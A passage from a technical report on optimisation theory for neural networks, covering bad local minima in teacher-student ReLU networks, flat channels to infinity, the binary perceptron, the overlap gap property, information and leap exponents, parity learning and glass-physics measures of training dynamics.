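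½ · γ/(1 − γ) · uᵀBu,

where B is the average over examples of a σ″(w·x) xxᵀ multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If B has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some u lowers the loss for every γ other than 0 and 1. If all its eigenvalues have the same sign, part of the line remains a minimum.

Both cases occur in practice. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with two inputs, one output and no biases (adjustable constants added to a neuron's input). Between 10 and 30 per cent of the runs ended on a stable stretch of such a line, with duplicated neurons. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stable stretches.

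A ReLU is not smooth at zero, so it needs a separate proof. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, give one for networks trained to match another network with k neurons. If the trained network has at most k neurons and the lengths of their weight vectors add up to no more than k at a bad minimum, then splitting a suitable neuron turns that minimum into a saddle. They could not prove that every bad minimum meets the condition on lengths, but all the bad minima they found by gradient descent in networks with 6 to 100 neurons did. Splitting any neuron at those minima produced a saddle.

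The result covers only minima inherited from the narrower network, so it doesn't rule out new ones created by the extra neuron. Adding neurons also has a drawback near the global minima. At equal width, the loss curves upward in every direction at each global minimum, but with any extra neurons, there are points arbitrarily close to the global minima where it curves downward in some direction.

### Bad minima in networks that learn from a teacher

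In a teacher-student model, a fixed "teacher" network supplies the target outputs and a "student" of the same design learns to reproduce them. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, it can reach zero loss, so any minimum with positive loss is bad. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies students whose output is an unweighted sum of ReLUs. The inputs are normally distributed and unlimited in number, and the teacher's k weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. Other theorists had hoped to prove that this problem has no bad minima.

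Safran and Shamir proved that the loss can have local minima above zero when the trained network and the teacher network it learns to match have the same number of neurons, from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, then used exact computer arithmetic to bound the gradient, the curvature and how fast the curvature could change. These bounds imply that a local minimum lies within about two millionths of the stopping point and that its loss is above zero. The result also holds for inputs of any higher dimension, and for nearly all randomly chosen teachers when the dimension is large.

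At the bad minimum for six neurons, five student neurons almost match their teachers, each with a weight of 0.99 along its teacher's direction. The sixth points the wrong way, with a weight of −0.60 along its teacher's direction, and the other five have each turned slightly towards the sixth teacher's direction to compensate. The loss is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for a student that always returns the average target, so the trapped student is close to perfect by training loss even though one of its neurons is badly wrong.

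### Sorting the minima into families

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, describe such minima by a few summary numbers. For normally distributed inputs, the average product of the outputs of two ReLU neurons with weight vectors w and v depends only on their lengths and the angle θ between them:

(|w||v|/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

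Expanding the squared loss gives only averages of this kind, so the loss is a function of the overlaps, the scalar products between student neurons and between students and teachers. A student with 17 neurons and 784 inputs has 13,328 weights, but 442 overlaps determine its loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps, they also determine its whole course of training.

The trained students ended at a few separate levels of loss. Huang and colleagues found that each level corresponds to the number of student neurons that point away from their teachers. They then assumed that these neurons all have the same pattern of overlaps, and that the same is true of the remaining neurons. This reduces the 442 unknowns to at most 11, and the solutions reproduce the observed levels of loss. The equations for critical points are exact, but the grouping is an assumption that the simulations support,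 so the analysis does not prove that there are no other kinds of minima.

Both teams counted how often gradient descent from random weights ended in a bad minimum. Safran and Shamir made 1,000 runs for each size, and Huang and colleagues made 10,000.

| Teacher neurons | Equal width: Safran and Shamir | Equal width: Huang and colleagues | One extra neuron: Safran and Shamir | One extra neuron: Huang and colleagues |
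|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0 | – |
| 7 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 0 | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 21.8% | 21.2% | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 11 | 45.5% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| 13 | 73.0% | 63.9% | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 71.7% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 18.0% | 28.6% |
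| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.8% | – | – |

When the student and teacher have the same width, trapping is rare in small networks but becomes the usual outcome as they grow, and the two teams' results agree closely. Giving the student one extra neuron helps at every size, but with a 19-neuron teacher, about half the runs still get trapped. The risk therefore depends on how much wider the student is than the teacher, and a large student can be trapped more often than a small one.

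With one extra neuron, the family of minima with a single wrong-way neuron disappears, as neuron splitting would suggest. Huang and colleagues placed a student at one of the old minima and disturbed its weights slightly. At equal width the student returned to the minimum, but with an extra neuron it escaped. Families with two or more wrong-way neurons persist, in forms that do not come from adding an idle neuron to a smaller network's minimum. These are new minima of the kind the splitting theorem could not exclude.

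Training rarely ends in a bad minimum when the student has two more neurons than the teacher. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima with two or more extra neurons, in students of up to 20 neurons. For a 17-neuron teacher, Huang and colleagues found that 99.6 per cent of 10,000 runs reached the global minimum and 36 runs ended in a bad one. However, another of their tables gives 77.5 per cent for gradient descent at the same sizes, so their counts are inconsistent.

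Extra neurons help only if training can switch them off. When every student neuron was held at a fixed length, two surplus neurons kept contributing to the output, and the lowest loss reached was 0.355. The noise from training on one example at a time does not help trapped runs escape either, at least for small learning rates. If each step uses a fresh example and the learning rate shrinks as the input dimension grows, SGD follows the same path as gradient descent and stops at the same minima.

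An exploratory calculation in Huang's master's thesis, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), examined paths between bad minima. At equal width, the loss rose visibly along the paths, so the barriers are energetic. With one extra neuron, paths between some of the remaining bad minima moved towards the global minimum instead.

### Flat channels to infinity

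Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in the loss landscape along which the loss keeps falling, but ever more slowly, so training can seem to have stopped at a minimum when it hasn't reached one. Along a channel, two neurons' input weights become more and more alike, while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. The channels run alongside the lines of critical points that neuron duplication creates.

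Two large, nearly cancelling neurons can do something useful together. If their input weights are w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and their output weights are a/(2ε) and −a/(2ε), their sum is

a[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)]/(2ε).

As ε shrinks, this approaches a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that depends on w·x. No pair of ordinary neurons with finite weights computes this function exactly, so the network approaches it as its output weights diverge.

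The slope along the channel is proportional to ε³ and the output weights are proportional to 1/ε, so when the weights have grown tenfold, the slope is a thousand times smaller. Standard training then appears to have converged at finite weights. The curvature across the channel also keeps increasing, which may stop gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η, since it cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η.

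Training entered channels with substantial probability on every data set that Martinelli and colleagues tried, and did so more often when the target function was rough. The final losses resembled those at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel is not necessarily bad. In a toy problem with two neurons, the best solution lay infinitely far along one channel. SGD and Adam, a widely used variant of it, reached the channel's entrance and stalled there. This meets the definition of a trap, even though the loss keeps decreasing along the channel.

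The evidence for minima at infinity is firm only in the toy problem, where it comes from an expansion of the loss for small ε. In larger examples, the evidence is that the loss kept falling when the experimenters repeatedly divided ε by a constant and resumed training. They used smooth activation functions, and it is still unclear to what extent the channels occur with ReLUs or in large models.

### Isolated solutions and dense clusters in the binary perceptron

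A landscape can also contain many perfect solutions that are hard to reach because each is isolated from the others. The standard example is the binary perceptron, whose weights are each +1 or −1. It sorts patterns of +1s and −1s into two classes by the sign of their weighted sum. With random patterns and random labels, perfect solutions exist up to about 0.83 patterns per weight.

A rough count shows why a typical solution is isolated. Suppose a perceptron with 10,001 weights classifies 5,000 random patterns correctly. For about 80 of those patterns, the weighted sum is only just on the right side of zero, so flipping any weight that contributes to the correct sign reverses the answer. A given weight has about a one-in-two chance of contributing that way in each of the 80 patterns, so the chance that flipping it breaks none of them is about 2⁻⁸⁰. Even with 10,001 weights to try, the chance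 that any single flip gives another solution is about 1 in 10²⁰. Flipping several weights together offers more combinations but puts more patterns at risk, and by the same count the nearest other solution is roughly 30 flips away.

Simple algorithms solve large instances, even though this picture suggests that local search should fail. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016), Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues attribute this to rare regions where solutions are densely packed. They counted the solutions within a given distance of a reference setting and looked for settings where that number is unusually large. Simple algorithms find the solutions in these clusters, which are so small a share of the total that a count of typical solutions misses them.

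Baldassi and colleagues also used this explanation to design a search method. They ran several copies of the network at once and added an attraction between them, which favours regions where many good settings lie close together. This made simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse settings less often as it proceeds, much faster on large problems.

The description of the clusters relies largely on non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and random labels contain no rule to learn. Even so, the perceptron shows that counting solutions, or describing the typical one, can mislead about which solutions training finds. This is because an algorithm does not pick solutions at random, and it may nearly always reach a kind that makes up a negligible share of the total.

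### The overlap gap property

A proof that algorithms fail must therefore cover rare solutions as well as typical ones. The overlap gap property, which Gamarnik reviews in *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), covers both. A random optimisation problem has this property if, for some distances ν₁ < ν₂, any two near-optimal solutions are either closer than ν₁ or farther apart than ν₂. The perceptron's dense clusters violate this condition because they contain solutions at a whole range of distances from one another.

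The property rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when their input does. Suppose we run such an algorithm on a random instance of the problem, then change the instance a little at a time until it is completely new, rerunning the algorithm after each change. Near-optimal solutions of two unrelated instances are far apart, so the output has to move a long way in small steps. At some step, its distance from the first output must fall between ν₁ and ν₂. If the gap also holds between solutions of different instances along the way, no near-optimal solution exists at that distance, so the algorithm fails at that step.

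Stable algorithms include those that set each variable using only a limited neighbourhood, those that compute their output as a low-degree polynomial of the data, and gradient descent with thermal noise run for a limited time. The p-spin models with an even p of at least 4 have an overlap gap near their lowest energies, so these methods cannot reach the bottom of those landscapes. The argument does not rule out unstable methods such as Gaussian elimination, which quickly solves random systems of equations in binary arithmetic even when they have an overlap gap.

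In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022), Gamarnik, Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu proved a version of the gap for a variant of the perceptron, using groups of several solutions instead of pairs. The gap exists when there are many patterns per weight, but an efficient algorithm can find a solution when there are few. Proving a comparable result for a deep network would require a model of its training data, because the gap is defined for random problems and real data have structure.

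### Whether training reaches the bad minima

The existence of a bad minimum is little help in predicting how often training ends there. In any ReLU network with biases, sufficiently negative biases switch off every hidden neuron on every training example. The loss is constant nearby, so that setting is a weak local minimum, and usually a bad one. But the usual random starting weights leave each neuron on for about half of the inputs, and training seldom switches off all the neurons.

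At the other extreme, theorists can construct small data sets for which even a single neuron has many bad minima. Safran and Shamir cite an earlier proof that, on such data, the chance of starting in the basin of a bad minimum approaches certainty exponentially fast as the input dimension grows. In their own model, the share of runs that get trapped spans almost the whole range between these extremes. With nine neurons in the student and eight in the teacher, only one run in 1,000 was trapped, and the proof that a bad minimum exists in that case rests on that run. When the student and teacher each had 20 neurons, 94 per cent of runs were trapped.

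These percentages also depend on the starting point. Safran and Shamir drew every weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/k, and other distributions could give other rates. Safran and colleagues proved that, at equal width, gradient descent with small enough steps always succeeds if it starts close enough to a global minimum, so one run can get trapped while another on the same landscape does not. Huang and colleagues leave the sizes of the basins under different starting distributions to future work. Without those sizes, a theorem about minima does not give the probability of being trapped. Finding it requires following training from its random start, which theorists can do exactly only in simplified models.

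## Solved models of how fast training finds a weak signal

In some simplified models, theorists can follow training from its random start to the solution. The simplest have a single correct direction in a high-dimensional space, and the expected loss depends only on how closely the learned direction matches it. The random starting direction matches very poorly, and the slope of the loss near that start determines how long training takes. For some targets, training takes so long that it is trapped in practice, even though the loss falls all the way to the solution.

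### Overlap and the information exponent

Suppose each input x consists of d independent standard normal numbers, and the target is y = f(s), where s = v·x and v is an unknown vector of length 1. The network is a single neuron that computes f(w·x), and training adjusts w, which also has length 1. The overlap m = w·v is 1 when the network has found the true direction v and 0 when w is perpendicular to v.

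A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.01 when d = 10,000. At that d, the chance that the overlap exceeds 0.5 is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰, so repeated random starts do not help. Half of all starts have a negative overlap, but the calculations below assume a positive one.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how the expected squared loss depends on m. They expand f in Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins with 1, s, s² − 1 and s³ − 3s and whose members are uncorrelated when s is a standard normal variable. If uⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th polynomial, scaled to have variance 1, the loss is

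2 Σ uⱼ²(1 − mʲ),

plus a constant if the targets are noisy. The information exponent k is the smallest j, from 1 upwards, for which uⱼ is not zero. It is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for s² and 3 for s³ − 3s.

A small change to the target can change the exponent. The function s³ has exponent 1 because it contains a multiple of s, and its loss is 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³). Subtracting 3s from the function removes that part and leaves a loss of 12(1 − m³). At m = 0.01, the loss falls at a rate of 18 per unit of overlap for s³ and 0.0036 for s³ − 3s, which is 5,000 times slower.

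### The time to escape a random start

Near m = 0 the slope is proportional to m^(k−1), so with a suitable unit of time, gradient descent follows

dm/dt = m^(k−1).

This leaves out a factor that matters only when m is close to 1. The time to go from a starting overlap m₀ to 1 is ln(1/m₀) for k = 2 and (m₀^(−(k−2)) − 1)/(k − 2) for larger k. The table gives this time for m₀ = 0.01, along with the number of examples needed by one-pass SGD, which uses each example once.

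| Exponent k | Example of a target | Time from m = 0.01 to m = 1 | Order of examples needed | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 0.99 | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | s² | 4.6 | d log d | 10⁵ |
| 3 | s³ − 3s | 99 | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | s⁴ − 6s² + 3 | 5,000 | d³ | 10¹² |

Almost all of this time passes before the loss falls noticeably. For k = 4, raising the overlap m from 0.01 to 0.02 takes three quarters of the run. When m reaches 0.1, 99 per cent of the time has passed, but the loss has fallen by only 0.01 per cent of its starting value.

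The sample counts in the table grow faster than the escape times because single examples are noisy. Suppose each SGD step moves the weights by δ/d times the gradient. The signal then raises m by about (δ/d)m^(k−1) per step, so at a fixed δ the escape would take about d^(k/2) steps for k of 3 or more. Each example also changes m randomly by about δ/d. Over M steps, these random changes add up to about δ√M/d, which must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d or the signal is lost, so δ can be at most about √(d/M). Reducing δ lengthens the escape in proportion to 1/δ, and combining this with the limit on δ gives M ≈ d^(k−1).

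Ben Arous and colleagues proved that about this many examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that fewer are not enough when δ is as small as this argument requires. For larger, fixed δ, they ruled out success only for fewer than about d^(k/2) examples.

They also ran SGD with d = 3,000. Starting from an overlap of 0.5, it found the direction for both s² and s³ − 3s using 1.5 million examples. From random starts, SGD needed tens of millions of examples for s³ − 3s, nearly all of them for the initial search. A better starting point would therefore remove most of the difficulty.

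In this report's terms, the search is a plateau. It becomes a trap if the data or time runs out before SGD finds the direction, even though no barrier separates the start from the solution. The plateau can also be endless if the neuron's function g differs from the target's f, because the slope depends on the products of their Hermite coefficients. If f is s² − 1 and g is s, every product is zero, so the loss is the same at every overlap and SGD moves randomly without learning the direction. If the lowest-order nonzero product is negative, the loss rises with the overlap m, and Ben Arous and colleagues argue that SGD does not find the direction in time polynomial in d.

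### What changes when training reuses data

Networks often train on the same examples many times, which can break the limit set by the information exponent. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) shows how this happens when SGD takes two steps on each example. The first step on an example (x, y) adds a multiple of yx to the weights. This barely changes the neuron's weighted input on a fresh example x′, because x·x′ is only about √d. On the same example, the change is proportional to y|x|², which is much larger because |x|² is about d. The gradient at the second step therefore contains higher powers of y, as if training had transformed the targets.

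A transformed target can be much easier to learn. For y = s³ − 3s, the average of ys is zero, so the first gradient contains almost no information about the direction. The average of y³s is 324, so a gradient that contains y³ points towards the direction.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on one batch of order d examples are enough for a substantial overlap whenever some polynomial of y is correlated with s. The proof requires a smooth activation function that meets some further conditions. In their simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap for s³ − 3s, while one-pass training learned nothing.

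Neither method learned the even target s⁴ − 6s² + 3 within a fixed number of steps. An even function has the same value at s and −s, so no function of y can be correlated with s. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of y can produce, and it is at least 2 for even targets. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that reusing the whole data set still has an advantage for such targets, but transforming y cannot explain this advantage because it does not remove the factor of log d.

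It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary training with small steps. Dandi and colleagues expect the benefit to extend to gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds it puzzling that the best proven guarantees for gradient flow on a fixed data set still depend on the information exponent. Some noisy training methods for very wide networks need as few examples as any method could, but according to the *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), they need exponential memory or running time.

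### Success among exponentially many bad minima

In the models described so far, the expected loss is smooth, and training is slow because the slope is small. With a limited data set, the loss also has random bumps, and gradient flow may stop at one of them. The spiked matrix-tensor model includes both effects. It adds a hidden signal to the p-spin model, the standard model of a glass.

The signal is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The data are a noisy table of the products of pairs of its entries, with noise variance Δ₂, and a noisy table of the products of p entries at a time, with noise variance Δₚ. The loss for a trial vector with overlap m consists of the random energy of a glass and a signal part,

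−m²/(2Δ₂) − mᵖ/(pΔₚ).

*Passed & Spurious* (Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues, 2019) calculated the expected number of local minima at each overlap with the signal and compared it with the outcome of gradient flow. Gradient flow found the signal at noise levels where exponentially many minima still had no overlap with the signal. It also slowed drastically in a region with no bad minima, so the number of minima did not predict whether gradient flow would succeed or how fast it would be.

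*Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) traces this success to a change in the states where gradient flow would otherwise stall. At a random start, the overlap with the signal is almost zero, so the signal hardly affects the slope. Gradient flow therefore descends as it would in a pure glass and approaches the threshold energy, where the band of Hessian eigenvalues has its lower edge exactly at zero and the p-spin model stalls.

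The signal adds a downward curvature in one direction, its own. Measured against the spread of the random curvatures, its strength is

θ = (1/Δ₂)/√((p − 1)/Δₚ + 1/Δ₂).

If θ is at most 1, this contribution is too small relative to the random curvatures to change the band. If θ exceeds 1, one eigenvalue separates from the bottom of the band, which is called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Because the band ends at zero, this eigenvalue is negative, and its eigenvector partly aligns with the signal. The former minimum is now a saddle with a downhill direction towards the signal. A small overlap with the signal then grows exponentially, and the run leaves the plateau.

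Minima with lower loss can remain minima after this change. The band of Hessian eigenvalues at these minima lies above zero, so an eigenvalue can separate from the band and still be positive. These minima do not trap gradient flow, because a random start almost never lies in their basins of attraction and the run turns towards the signal before it reaches their loss.

For p = 3 and Δₚ = 1, θ reaches 1 when the signal strength 1/Δ₂ is 2. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved the equations of motion for four signal strengths around 2.

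| Signal strength 1/Δ₂ | θ | Lowest curvature at the threshold | Bad minima with no overlap | Outcome of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | Exponentially many | Stalls at the threshold |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | 0 | Exponentially many | Stalls at the threshold |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | −0.02 | Exponentially many | Stalls for a while, then finds the signal |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | −0.10 | None | Stalls more briefly, then finds the signal |

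The condition θ = 1 agrees with earlier numerical estimates of where gradient flow begins to succeed. An analysis of how a small overlap grows during training gives the same condition. Both derivations use physics arguments that are not fully rigorous, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues say the threshold is, mathematically, a conjecture.

At signal strengths between 1 and 2, gradient flow fails to find the signal, but another algorithm, approximate message passing, can find it. The data therefore contain enough information, and the failure comes from gradient flow itself.

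### The same instability in phase retrieval

Phase retrieval means recovering a hidden vector from the sizes of its projections, without their signs. It corresponds to the target s² and arises in imaging when a detector records intensity but not phase. The important quantity is α, the number of examples per dimension.

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, ran gradient descent from random starts with d = 16,384. At α = 6 the loss stayed high, while at 18 and 24 it quickly fell to zero. At 12 some runs succeeded and others stayed on the plateau for a long time. Shuffling the labels left no vector to recover, and the loss then settled at the same level that runs with the true labels approached before dropping. In a smaller system, one Hessian eigenvalue separated from the band as the loss reached this level, as in the spiked model.

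By their calculation, the change occurs at α = 13.8, or about 226,000 examples for d = 16,384. Approximate message passing needs only α = 1.13. The estimate of 13.8 relies on a non-rigorous approximation from spin glass theory, and the simulations show strong finite-size effects. A run with d = 2,048 escaped at α = 10, well below the predicted value.

The shape of the landscape early in training may explain such escapes. *From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) followed the Hessian throughout the descent. With enough data, the Hessian near the random start has a downward direction pointing towards the signal, but this direction can disappear as the loss falls, leaving the run trapped among bad minima. In a finite system, the starting overlap with the signal is small but not zero, so training may make enough progress before the direction disappears. The paper concludes that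 choosing a starting point from the Hessian's early directions could help considerably.

*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) derives formulas that count the local minima of phase retrieval and describe their curvature, but leaves the rarer kinds of minima to later work. Those rarer kinds could matter for training, since in the binary perceptron simple algorithms find solutions that are a tiny share of the total.

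### Targets that guide their own search

A target that depends on several directions can be easier to learn than one that depends on a single hard one, because the easy parts can lead to the others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1. One is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄, where the four relevant inputs are hidden among d. The other is a staircase:

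z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

In a neuron with small random weights, the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ gives the weight w₁ a gradient of about w₂w₃w₄. Each weight is about 1/√d, so at d = 10,000 this gradient is around a millionth. The term z₁ in the staircase gives w₁ a gradient of order 1, so the network soon learns w₁. The term z₁z₂ then gives w₂ a gradient of about w₁, which is no longer small. In the same way, each input the network learns makes the next one easy to find.

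The leap measures the largest gap in such a staircase. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase above has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ the leap is also 4, since the last term adds z₄ to z₇. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of 2 or more, and about d steps for a leap of 1. An extra term can therefore make learning much faster. By this estimate, learning a product of eight inputs takes about d⁷ steps, but only about d³ if the target also contains the product of four of them.

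In one experiment with d = 100, a network of 300 neurons learned a target with four terms, which depended on input 1, inputs 1–5, inputs 1–9 and inputs 1–14 respectively. It learned the terms in that order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as predicted from their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The test error fell in four stages, with long plateaus between them.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for some targets with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, assuming that the layers are trained separately and the leaps grow as training proceeds. An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), shows that a leap of 1 is necessary for learning in on the order of d steps, and sufficient except for rare choices of coefficients that cancel the gradient.

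Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to about d^(L/2) at best. Dandi and colleagues disproved this by showing that on the order of d examples are enough for a large class of targets, whatever their leap. The leap therefore describes one-pass training well but overestimates how many examples some targets need when training reuses data.

### Parities and gradients without information

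A parity is the product of a subset of the d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. A random subset contains about half the inputs, so the parity's leap is about d/2 and the predicted training time is impractically long. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without analyzing the course of training, by showing that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target.

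For squared loss, the gradient with respect to one weight is the average of (output − y)g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the average of yg(x) depends on the target. The 2ᵈ parities of d inputs are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of this average, summed over all parities, equal the average of g(x)². For a typical parity, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is thus smaller than the typical size of g by a factor of 2^(d/2), which is about 33,000 for 30 inputs and about 10¹⁵ for 100. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) calls such a gradient "not informative", because changing the target hardly affects the course of training.

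The argument applies at every setting of the weights and to any architecture, so making the network wider or deeper does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a method using approximate gradients needs exponentially many steps to learn a random parity. The examples do, however, contain enough information to identify the parity. Each one is an equation in binary arithmetic, and Gaussian elimination can find the parity from little more than d of them.

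This result does not rule out SGD learning a parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the gradients on individual random examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity with the right algorithm, even though their average does not. Its predecessor, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), suggests that specially designed starting weights could let gradient descent do this in polynomial time. The result is therefore strong evidence about networks with ordinary random starting weights, but weaker evidence about gradient methods in general.

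### From saddle to saddle

The stages in the staircase experiment are an example of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training repeatedly slows near a saddle and then drops towards the next one. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why the solutions become more complex at each stage. It measures complexity by the number of units the network effectively uses, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the input).

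As with neuron splitting, the best solution with one unit is usually a saddle in a wider network whose extra units are duplicates or have zero weights. The best solution with two units is usually a saddle too if the task needs three. Paths connect these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a network that starts with duplicated units behaves like a narrower one until it reaches the next critical point.

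Real training starts with units that differ, and it stays near these paths only if some weights grow much faster than others. Zhang and colleagues identify two causes of this. In linear networks, the cause is the data. Small weights grow like e^(st) along each direction, where s is the strength of the input-output correlation in that direction. Suppose the weights start at 0.0001 and two directions have strengths of 2 and 1. The weights along the stronger direction reach about 1 at time 4.6, when those along the weaker direction are still about 0.01. The weaker direction's weights reach 1 at about time 9.2, and the loss plateaus in between. If the strengths are 2 and 1.8, the weaker direction's weights are already at 0.4 when the stronger direction's reach 1, so the loss barely plateaus.

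In networks with quadratic units, the cause is the starting weights. In the simplest case, each unit grows according to dm/dt = m², the same equation as for an information exponent of 3. A unit that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at time 49. By then, a unit that started at 0.01 has reached only just under 0.02. So one unit produces nearly all of the network's output while the rest stay close to zero. Zhang and colleagues use these two mechanisms to predict how the data and the starting weights affect the number and length of the plateaus.

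In this account, a long plateau at a simple solution is a normal stage of learning, and training may reach the next solution without intervention. The results on saddles and connecting paths cover many architectures, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, and part of it is heuristic.

### Width in quadratic networks

Quadratic networks also give a more realistic estimate of how much width training needs to avoid bad solutions. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies a quadratic student network that learns from a quadratic teacher. The number of neurons in each grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples grows as d². For d = 1,000, there would be on the order of a thousand neurons and a million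 examples.

The output of such a network depends on its weight matrix W only through the product Z = WWᵀ. If the loss function is convex, the loss is also convex in Z. With at least d neurons, W can produce every allowed Z, and earlier work had shown that gradient flow then reaches the global minimum. With fewer neurons, W can produce only some of these matrices, and the guarantee no longer holds.

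Martin and colleagues find that gradient flow still reaches the global minimum of a loss that penalizes large weights with somewhat fewer than d neurons. Below a threshold width, training ends at solutions with higher loss. The required width is thus on the order of the square root of the number of examples. General theorems on connected low-loss regions require at least as many neurons as examples, which would be a million here.

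However, the setting is narrower. The derivation replaces the network's inputs with random matrices that have the same covariances, and it simplifies the behaviour at long times. Simulations support both steps, but neither has been proved.

### What Gaussian inputs and small networks leave unproved

With independent Gaussian inputs, every direction looks the same until training uses the labels, so a random start has an overlap of only 1/√d. In real data, some directions vary much more than others. Training could find the signal sooner if the useful directions are among the high-variance ones, and later if they are not. A network that has already learned a related task may also start closer to the solution. For an exponent of 4, starting at an overlap of 0.1 instead of 0.01 reduces the search time from 5,000 to 50. None of the theorems establishes which of these cases applies to photographs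 or text.

A high exponent also requires an exact cancellation that a real task is unlikely to have. The target s³ − 2.9s has an exponent of 1, and s³ − 3s has an exponent of 3. At an overlap of 0.01, though, the slope for the first target is only about six and a half times as steep as for the second. In practice, the size of the easy part matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

The networks in these models have one or two trained layers, and most use units that match the target's form. Conclusions from one type of unit may not hold for another. For example, quadratic networks above the threshold width reach the global minimum, but two-layer ReLU networks can end in bad minima even when they are wider than their teacher. Huang and colleagues warn that common simplifying assumptions can miss essential features of the landscape even in minimal networks.

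The models also offer little evidence about whether training will find the intended solution or a shortcut. In the single-direction models, only one direction fits the data, up to its sign, and all the remaining loss pushes training towards it. None of these models includes a competing rule like the location rule for stars and moons, which can remove nearly all of the loss before the network has learned shape.

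## Training dynamics measured with the tools of glass physics

Physicists can recognise a glass by measuring how its motion slows with age, without mapping its energy landscape. The same measurements can be made on a neural network using only copies of its weights saved during training, so researchers can apply them to real images and practical architectures, which the solved models leave out.

### Two measures of movement

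Both measures compare the weights at a waiting time t_w after the start of training with the weights at a later time t_w + t. The mean-square displacement averages the squared changes over all N weights:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/N) Σ [w_i(t_w + t) − w_i(t_w)]².

The overlap function is the share of weights that have changed by less than a chosen threshold ε. Suppose four weights change by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.5. The mean-square displacement is 0.063, nearly all of it from the last weight. With ε = 0.05 the overlap is 0.75, because three of the four weights changed by less than ε.

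These measures distinguish three kinds of motion: free diffusion, caging and aging. In free diffusion, random noise moves the weights and no slope holds them back. In caging, which is typical of dense liquids, a particle rattles among its neighbours for a long time before it escapes. In aging, the motion slows as the system gets older.

| Motion | Mean-square displacement | Overlap function |
|---|---|---|
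| Free diffusion | Grows in proportion to t, whatever the waiting time | Falls smoothly, in the end as 1/√t |
| Caging | Rises, levels off, then rises again | Falls a little, levels off, then falls again |
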